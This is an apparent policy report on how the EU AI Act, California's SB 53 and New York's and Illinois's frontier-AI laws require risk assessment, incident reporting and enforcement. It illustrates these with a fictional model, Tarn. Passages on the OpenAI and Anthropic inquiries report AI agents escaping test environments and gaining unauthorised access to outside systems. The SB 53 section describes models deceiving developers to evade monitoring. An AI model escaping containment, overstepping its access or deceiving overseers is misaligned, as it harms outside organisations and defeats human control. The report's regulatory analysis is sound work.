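> Without safeguards, Tarn took over 17 of 50 test networks, which places it in Tier 2 after we apply our safety margin. We estimate that it will lead to 0.2 additional serious attacks a year with our safeguards, and 4 without them. Doubling the estimate with safeguards gives 0.4, which is within our limit of 0.5. Our reasoning will no longer hold if more than 6 per cent of disguised requests get past the safeguards, or if Tarn takes over 40 per cent of the test networks.

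The report also includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators, and if there were none, the company explains which of the two exceptions applied. Smaller companies may give less detail.

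The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, and may receive it only on the day of release. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information from these summaries.

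The random samples help the AI Office check a company's account, but the office still relies largely on what the company chose to test. In an open letter of November 2026, three civil society organisations argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* makes the related criticism that biological risk assessments are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

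### Monitoring the model after release

Signatories must keep gathering information about a model while it is on the market, for example from user feedback, public forums and rewards for people who report flaws. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This access must include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

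A provider must update its model report when something materially undermines the reasons in it. For example, in September 2027 Fellside might want to let Tarn work on a single task for a week instead of a day, which might help Tarn break into more networks. Because Fellside is making the change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. If Fellside instead learned that an outsider had found a new way around the filters, it would have a "reasonable amount of time" to do both.

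The six-monthly update catches changes that no single event would reveal. A company can skip it if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk.

### Reporting serious incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm. It runs from the day the company knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

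| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company updates its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It may miss the deadlines for the first report only in exceptional circumstances, and it must keep its records for at least five years.

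Suppose that on 4 October 2027 Fellside learns that criminals used Tarn to shut down a hospital's computers. It has until 9 October to report the cyberattack, or until 6 October if the damage to the hospital's operations is irreversible. If a patient has died, a report on the death is due by 14 October, though the company would sensibly cover everything in the first one. Fellside might write:

> Attackers disabled patient records at a hospital in Lyon from 2 to 4 October. Our logs show that they used a stolen customer account to have Tarn search the network for weaknesses. We have closed the account and suspended unsupervised network access for all customers. We recommend that the authorities warn other hospitals that use the same remote-access software.

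The full analysis of the causes can follow. Meanwhile, the incident gives Fellside grounds to update its model report, since the company may have underestimated how often criminals would get past the safeguards.

The law is less clear about incidents before release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Act required a report in that case but might not in future ones. In October 2026, as the Commission investigated, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* also noted questions about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

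Signatories to the Code commit to reporting incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Code cannot extend the Act, so a company could argue that it had promised more than the law requires.

### What signing the Code changes

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as Mishcon de Reya reported. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Nvidia are not listed as signatories either.

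The main benefit of signing is a more predictable relationship with the AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Until August 2026, the Commission also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, but it can now fine them. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out how its safety practices align with the Code in July 2026.

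According to the Code's opening section, signing and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. The European Commission could still find that a signatory that followed every step had failed to mitigate a serious risk. The Commission also maintains that the Code creates no obligations of its own. If Fellside sent its model report a week late without permission, the Commission would presumably need to show a breach of Article 55 before fining it. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, but their duties under the Act remain.

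Companies that do not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55. They have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a *gap analysis*, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. If Fellside had not signed and had used no outside evaluators, it would have to identify that gap in its analysis and explain what it did instead, such as having a second internal team repeat the tests. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

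The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. GovAI reports that the Commission draws on the Code when assessing their alternatives. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler infers that the Office expects every provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. Meta can refuse to follow the Code's procedure, but it will probably have to produce much of the same evidence.

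The Commission does not appear to have revised the Code in 2026. In September its website still carried the July 2025 text, and the October report on responsibility for risk interprets that text without replacing it. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the two years run from publication. The Office would then invite signatories to sign any updated version.

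## How the EU checks and punishes failures to assess

Providers have had to assess systemic risk since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce this duty for the first year. During that year, its AI Office received information from providers and discussed their methods in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, test models, require changes and impose fines. It still describes the dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if they are not enough. Many disagreements about risk assessments will therefore probably never become public.

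Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to record which of their models get the extra time, and why. Eligibility could be disputed because the Commission treats a provider's later versions of a model as the same model. A provider that has kept fine-tuning a model from June 2025 might argue that the current version still has until August 2027, even if it is far more capable than the original.

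### From a request for information to withdrawal

In the earlier fictional example, criminals used Fellside's model Tarn to attack a hospital in October 2027. Suppose the AI Office suspects that Fellside underestimated this risk before release, and talks with the company have not resolved the matter.

The Commission would probably start with a request for information. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand the documents that Fellside must keep under the Act and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It might ask what evidence Fellside had for its guess that 10 per cent of criminal groups would try to use Tarn. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

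If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate Tarn under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the provider's paperwork is in order. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), could require Fellside to give evaluators Tarn's parameters, access to the computers that host it and every level of access that Fellside's own employees have. The Commission can also make Fellside switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

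The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. That could exclude some of the most experienced testers, since the Code of Practice directs providers to use outside evaluators, many of whom presumably work under contract.

The Commission can next request corrective measures under Article 93, such as stronger filters on Tarn's answers. This article is awkward to use for enforcing the duty to assess risk. It lets the Commission tell providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious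 and substantiated concern". It apparently can't use Article 93 just to make Fellside redo a poor assessment. It would have to test Tarn first, or rely on the threat of a fine for breaching Article 55. Fellside could also offer specific measures to reduce the risk, and the Commission could make those commitments binding and close the matter.

Article 93 also allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it has opened formal proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power, so a provider might challenge it in court. For a company that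 depends on one model, a few months outside the EU market could easily cost more than a fine.

### The fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules. It can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, fails to carry out a requested measure, or refuses to give access to a model for evaluation. The Commission does not have to take the earlier steps in order, so it could fine Fellside for a bad risk assessment without having evaluated Tarn.

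The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
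| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion |

If Fellside had a turnover of €10 billion, it could therefore be fined up to €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU maximum is heaviest for small providers relative to their size. For the company in the top row, €15 million is 15 per cent of turnover. But the Commission can set a much lower fine, since it has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments under the Code of Practice.

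Before fining Fellside, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. If fined, Fellside could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a new request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

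### Staff and scientific advice

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quoting a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At least a dozen companies have trained models above the EU's compute threshold, so the unit has about three staff for each company, and some companies have several models.

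The office will probably need outside help for any large evaluation. It has invited bids for a technical assistance contract on AI safety, including one part for testing AI agents, according to the European Commission. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, with a role in model testing. People who work with providers can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a provider's model can complain through a separate channel. Such reports could be especially useful for risk assessments, because outsiders rarely see more than a summary.

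A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Its members may not work for AI providers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel can send the office a *qualified alert* about a systemic risk if a simple majority of its members agree (31 if all 60 seats are filled). The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert, and the panel can't force it to investigate. A panel member who is leading a task can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of the members back the request, but the office can refuse.

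On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. By then the AI Office was looking into two such incidents.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged the documents insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information by mid-October. Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the office's first requests to leading providers covered external evaluation, how companies monitor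 the use of their models, and security, including whether developers test models in environments the models can't escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said that the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations. They also said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the Commission's public position on 6 December. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act, and opening an investigation would not be such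 a finding.

The Hugging Face incident began before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. OpenAI already had a duty to assess systemic risk, but it could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date. If either company has given a misleading answer to the formal requests since August, the Commission could probably fine it for that answer, even if it could not issue a fine over the original incident.

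The Commission also depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Bastians and Herbosch report that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office that its agents had disrupted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May 2026. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

### Whether the Act covers research and internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on the Act's exemption for research and development before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the law's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. A practical argument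 for a broad exemption is that developers have to test dangerous models to find out how dangerous they are, and might test less if a failed test could lead to a fine.

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to regulate these tests, but it doesn't show that the Act already does. The exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market, and a model can do damage in the EU even if no one has placed it on the market there.

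The Commission has a better argument when the model later goes on sale, because Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the Act's preamble calls for risk assessment along a model's entire lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the first large pre-training run. On this reading, a provider has to assess a model it intends to sell in the EU from the start of its development, but the Commission can enforce that duty only after the model's release.

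This reading may be enough for the OpenAI case. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the incident, but agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risks of developing and testing Sol, and examine the internal model's role as part of that. Its case would be much weaker if the internal model had acted alone. The same argument would work against Anthropic only if the model under test was on the EU market or on its way there.

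A developer that uses its most capable model to write its own software could come under the AI Act even if no customer uses that model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for non-essential internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk.

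The developer could reply that this reasoning is circular, because only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk in the Act's sense, and the definition excludes a model that is still in research and development. This is fairly convincing while researchers are experimenting with the model, but much less so once hundreds of employees rely on it every day.

Incident reporting may also miss cyberattacks, because the Act's definition of a "serious incident" does not mention them. Bastians and Herbosch point out that the closest category, serious harm to property, seems to cover only physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines do include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts.

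Even if the courts accept the Commission's reading, its promise not to enforce the Act during testing would limit what it can prevent. If two companies ran the same dangerous test with equally poor containment, only the one whose model escaped would be held accountable for its risk assessment.

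## What California and New York require of frontier developers

California's SB 53 largely avoids the EU's dispute over models that are still in research. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a frontier model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a model that never leaves its developer's computers can still pose such a risk. But SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and lets developers decide nearly all the content of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's text. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both impose the duties on catastrophic risk only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

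### The duties in SB 53

Under the statute that the California Legislature passed, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics. Five of them concern assessment directly:

- the thresholds the developer uses to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the protections it adds in response to its assessments;
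- how it reviews the assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- how it uses outside parties to assess the risks and the protections;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The rest are technical standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased models, incident response and internal governance. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

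Any frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in the model card that developers usually publish with a new model.

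Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set in writing.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

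Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties but face no penalty under the Act, because its penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model and hid a serious incident would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek the $1 million penalty.

### Whether SB 53 requires an assessment

SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to assess its models for catastrophic risk. It requires a framework describing how the developer "approaches" assessment, summaries of the assessments conducted under that framework, and a summary of "any assessment" of internal use. A developer that had conducted no assessments might therefore argue that it had none to summarise.

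That argument is weak when the clauses are read together. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no assessment procedure is not a framework. The developer must also follow its own procedure. If its framework commits it to testing every model before release, it breaks the law by releasing an untested model, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The legislature also directed that the Act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

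A developer could instead write a framework that commits it to assessing only models that beat a very high score on some public benchmark, so that it rarely has to assess any. SB 53 sets no minimum frequency and does not expressly require an assessment of every model. However, the report on each new model must summarise assessments and their results, which suggests that the legislature expected at least one each time. The better reading is that large developers must assess catastrophic risk, by whatever method their frameworks set out.

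Even on that reading, the Act requires less than a full risk assessment. The thresholds concern a model's capabilities, which a developer can test without estimating how likely or how severe the harm would be. The developer must explain how it considers the results when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't have to find the risk acceptable.

### What a thin framework still requires

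Suppose a company called Ingleby wants to do as little as possible. Its framework is three pages long. Before each release, two employees give the new model 20 tasks involving weapons, hacking and escaping human control. If the model completes more than 15, the chief executive decides whether to release it. Ingleby uses no outside evaluators. Once a year, a manager writes a one-page assessment of the company's internal use of its models.

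Ingleby would still have to:

- cover the other topics in its framework, such as the security of unreleased models;
- give the 20 tasks to every new model, because its framework says so;
- publish a summary of the results by the day of release, and disclose that no outsider took part;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the manager's assessment, and be ready to defend a yearly schedule as reasonable;
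- report critical safety incidents.

If Ingleby's next model completed 18 tasks, the company could release it with a report like this:

> We gave the model 20 tasks under our safety framework. It completed 18, which is above our threshold of 15. Our chief executive reviewed the result and approved the release. No third-party evaluators took part.

This would apparently comply with SB 53, but it would be embarrassing, and the law relies heavily on that embarrassment. Customers, journalists and legislators could see that Ingleby had released a model it considered potentially dangerous after a very weak test. Ingleby could reduce the embarrassment by raising its threshold to 19 just before the release. It would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days, so it could apparently do so after the model was on sale.

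California's Attorney General could sue if Ingleby skipped the tasks or described them as rigorous testing. If the framework covered only weapons, he could also argue that it did not comply, since the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and loss of control. He would have much more trouble arguing that 20 tasks are too few, because the Act sets no standard for test quality. A company that had signed the EU's Code of Practice could not use this framework, since the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations and, with limited exceptions, outside evaluators.

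### Which incidents developers must report

The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

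Most cyberattacks fall outside this list. In the earlier example, criminals used Fellside's model Tarn to shut down a hospital's computers, and the Code of Practice gave Fellside at most five days to report the attack. SB 53 would probably not require a report, even if a patient had died. Fellside had arguably not lost control of Tarn, because criminals were directing it, and an attack on one hospital is unlikely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes cyberattacks unless the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", although it includes expert-level help to people who build weapons.

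The Hugging Face breach is a closer case. No injuries were reported, so it would have to fall under the deception category. OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited flaws in the environment without deceiving anyone, or that the test was designed to bring out hacking. The state could reply that the test was for hacking, not for whether agents evade their developer's monitoring.

The deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly may get more time. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so a victim could alert the state before the developer does. However, the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

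### What New York copies and changes

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected in her memo on the bill that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes its main definitions, the ten framework topics and the transparency report almost word for word from California's SB 53, so the argument about whether California requires an assessment applies in New York too.

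The text published by the New York State Senate differs slightly in requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. This could matter for a company like Ingleby, because it would make a three-page framework easier to challenge.

Incident reports are due much sooner in New York than in California. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If that happened at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027, the developer would have to report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 7 January. If it also discovered the incident that Monday under SB 53, California's deadline would be 19 January.

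New York also gives its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, more control over developers' reporting schedules. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to consider seeking this agreement.

New York requires a *disclosure statement*, which has no equivalent in California. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing one and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the cutoff is 50 per cent. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

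A developer that fails to file must pay $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. That is a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million, but the list would make it easy to see which companies had not registered.

The maximum penalty for breaking the main duties is $1 million per violation in California. New York has the same maximum for a first violation but raises it to $3 million for each later one. If Ingleby skipped its 20 tasks for five models in a row, and the courts counted one violation per model, the maximum would be $5 million in California and $13 million in New York (1 + 4 × 3).

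The Department of Financial Services may matter more than these penalties. Its office can adopt rules to implement the Act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the agency administering California's law has no similar power, and describes the department as an active regulator with experience of cyber incident reports. The office could probably require longer summaries from Ingleby. Its authority to prescribe particular tests or require an audit would be weaker, because the clause on additional requirements mentions only reporting and publication, and the legislature had just removed an audit requirement from the Act.

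| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer approaches ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it handles the same ten |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
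| Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Ownership disclosure | None | At least every two years |
| Fees | None | A share of the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Rulemaking | Narrow, mainly on accepting federal incident-reporting standards | Broad, including additional reporting requirements |
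| Protection for whistleblowers | Specific rules for safety staff | None in the Act |
| External audit | None | None |

### The stronger bills that came first

Both states considered external audits and then dropped them. According to the legislative summary on LegiPlex, SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and show the Attorney General the unredacted report. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which recommended what it called a "trust, but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener then rewrote SB 53 along those lines, as his office announced in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

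An earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly audit starting in 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the delay was meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final Act does not require an audit. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

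New York's original law was stronger still. Besides banning the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, it required a yearly audit and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley. Developers would also have had to report more types of incidents, including unauthorised use of a frontier model and critical failures of technical controls, according to the National Law Review. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted that list much better than the current law's list.

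The amendments also reduced what New York can see. MultiState reports that the original law would have let the state's Attorney General read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. Developers in both states must now keep the unredacted text for five years, but neither law gives an agency routine access to it. Without that access or an audit, no one outside Ingleby would routinely check that it had given its model the 20 tasks.

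### Compliance in 2026

The public can see little so far of how SB 53 works in practice, because incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on incidents from 1 January 2027, but these will contain only anonymised totals. The Act doesn't require the office to publish how many internal-use summaries it receives. New York's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2028.

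The clearest public allegation of a violation concerns OpenAI. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the commitment is part of OpenAI's framework, failing to keep it could violate SB 53, even though the law does not itself require developers to publish full assessments.

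The Attorney General can enforce many promises against a developer with a detailed framework, but almost none against Ingleby. This gives developers an incentive to promise less, though they would have to publish and justify each cut. A company that sells to banks or governments may not want to explain why it now tests less.

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that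 agents had escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. One plausible reason is that SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while this suit also seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct. Another is that the attack may not have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 does not remove developers' duties under other laws, so complying with it would not protect OpenAI from this suit. The case may therefore put more pressure on developers to contain their tests than SB 53 has, without settling what SB 53 requires.

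Because so little information is public, the state depends partly on employees to reveal violations. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed that Ingleby had skipped its tests would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

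*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. According to the report, the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. That seems generous, since the Act gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's records or test its models. The report does acknowledge that California needs a stronger system for evaluation and must ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

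### Illinois and the bills in other states

Illinois has adopted the audit requirement that California and New York dropped. Its Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws of this kind. The unanimous House vote suggests that audit requirements can be easier to pass than their history in California and New York implies.

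The Act otherwise follows the same model. It has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's law, and a similar disclosure statement and fees. It also protects whistleblowers, as California's law does. The framework and audit duties start in 2028, but the clauses on transparency reports and incidents set no later start date, so they apparently apply from 1 January 2027.

Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied,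 describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

If Ingleby had to undergo this audit, the auditor could check whether its employees gave each model the 20 tasks. The auditor could recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but would have no clear basis for failing Ingleby even if the tasks were too easy. The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, so it might not reveal an incident that Ingleby had failed to report.

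The Illinois audit could become a national check because developers offer the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own only if the federal standard requires audits that are at least as strict.

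Illinois legislators also considered other bills. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined audits of large frontier developers with rules for chatbots. Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have qualified for this protection by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements. Both men later sponsored the Act that passed.

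Michigan and Massachusetts had not enacted their frontier bills by October 2026. AEI, which compared the three enacted laws that month, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Some Californian legislators now want to go much further. On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, they introduced several AI bills, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would build on SB 53. In *RTFB* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports the bill and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been.

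SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that developers can use for AI research, make them wait before using new models for that research, and set minimum spending on safety and security. White (2026) reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta presented the bill with Becker. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. The legislature begins work in earnest on 4 January 2027, three days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

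## Assessing AI that makes decisions about people in the EU and US states

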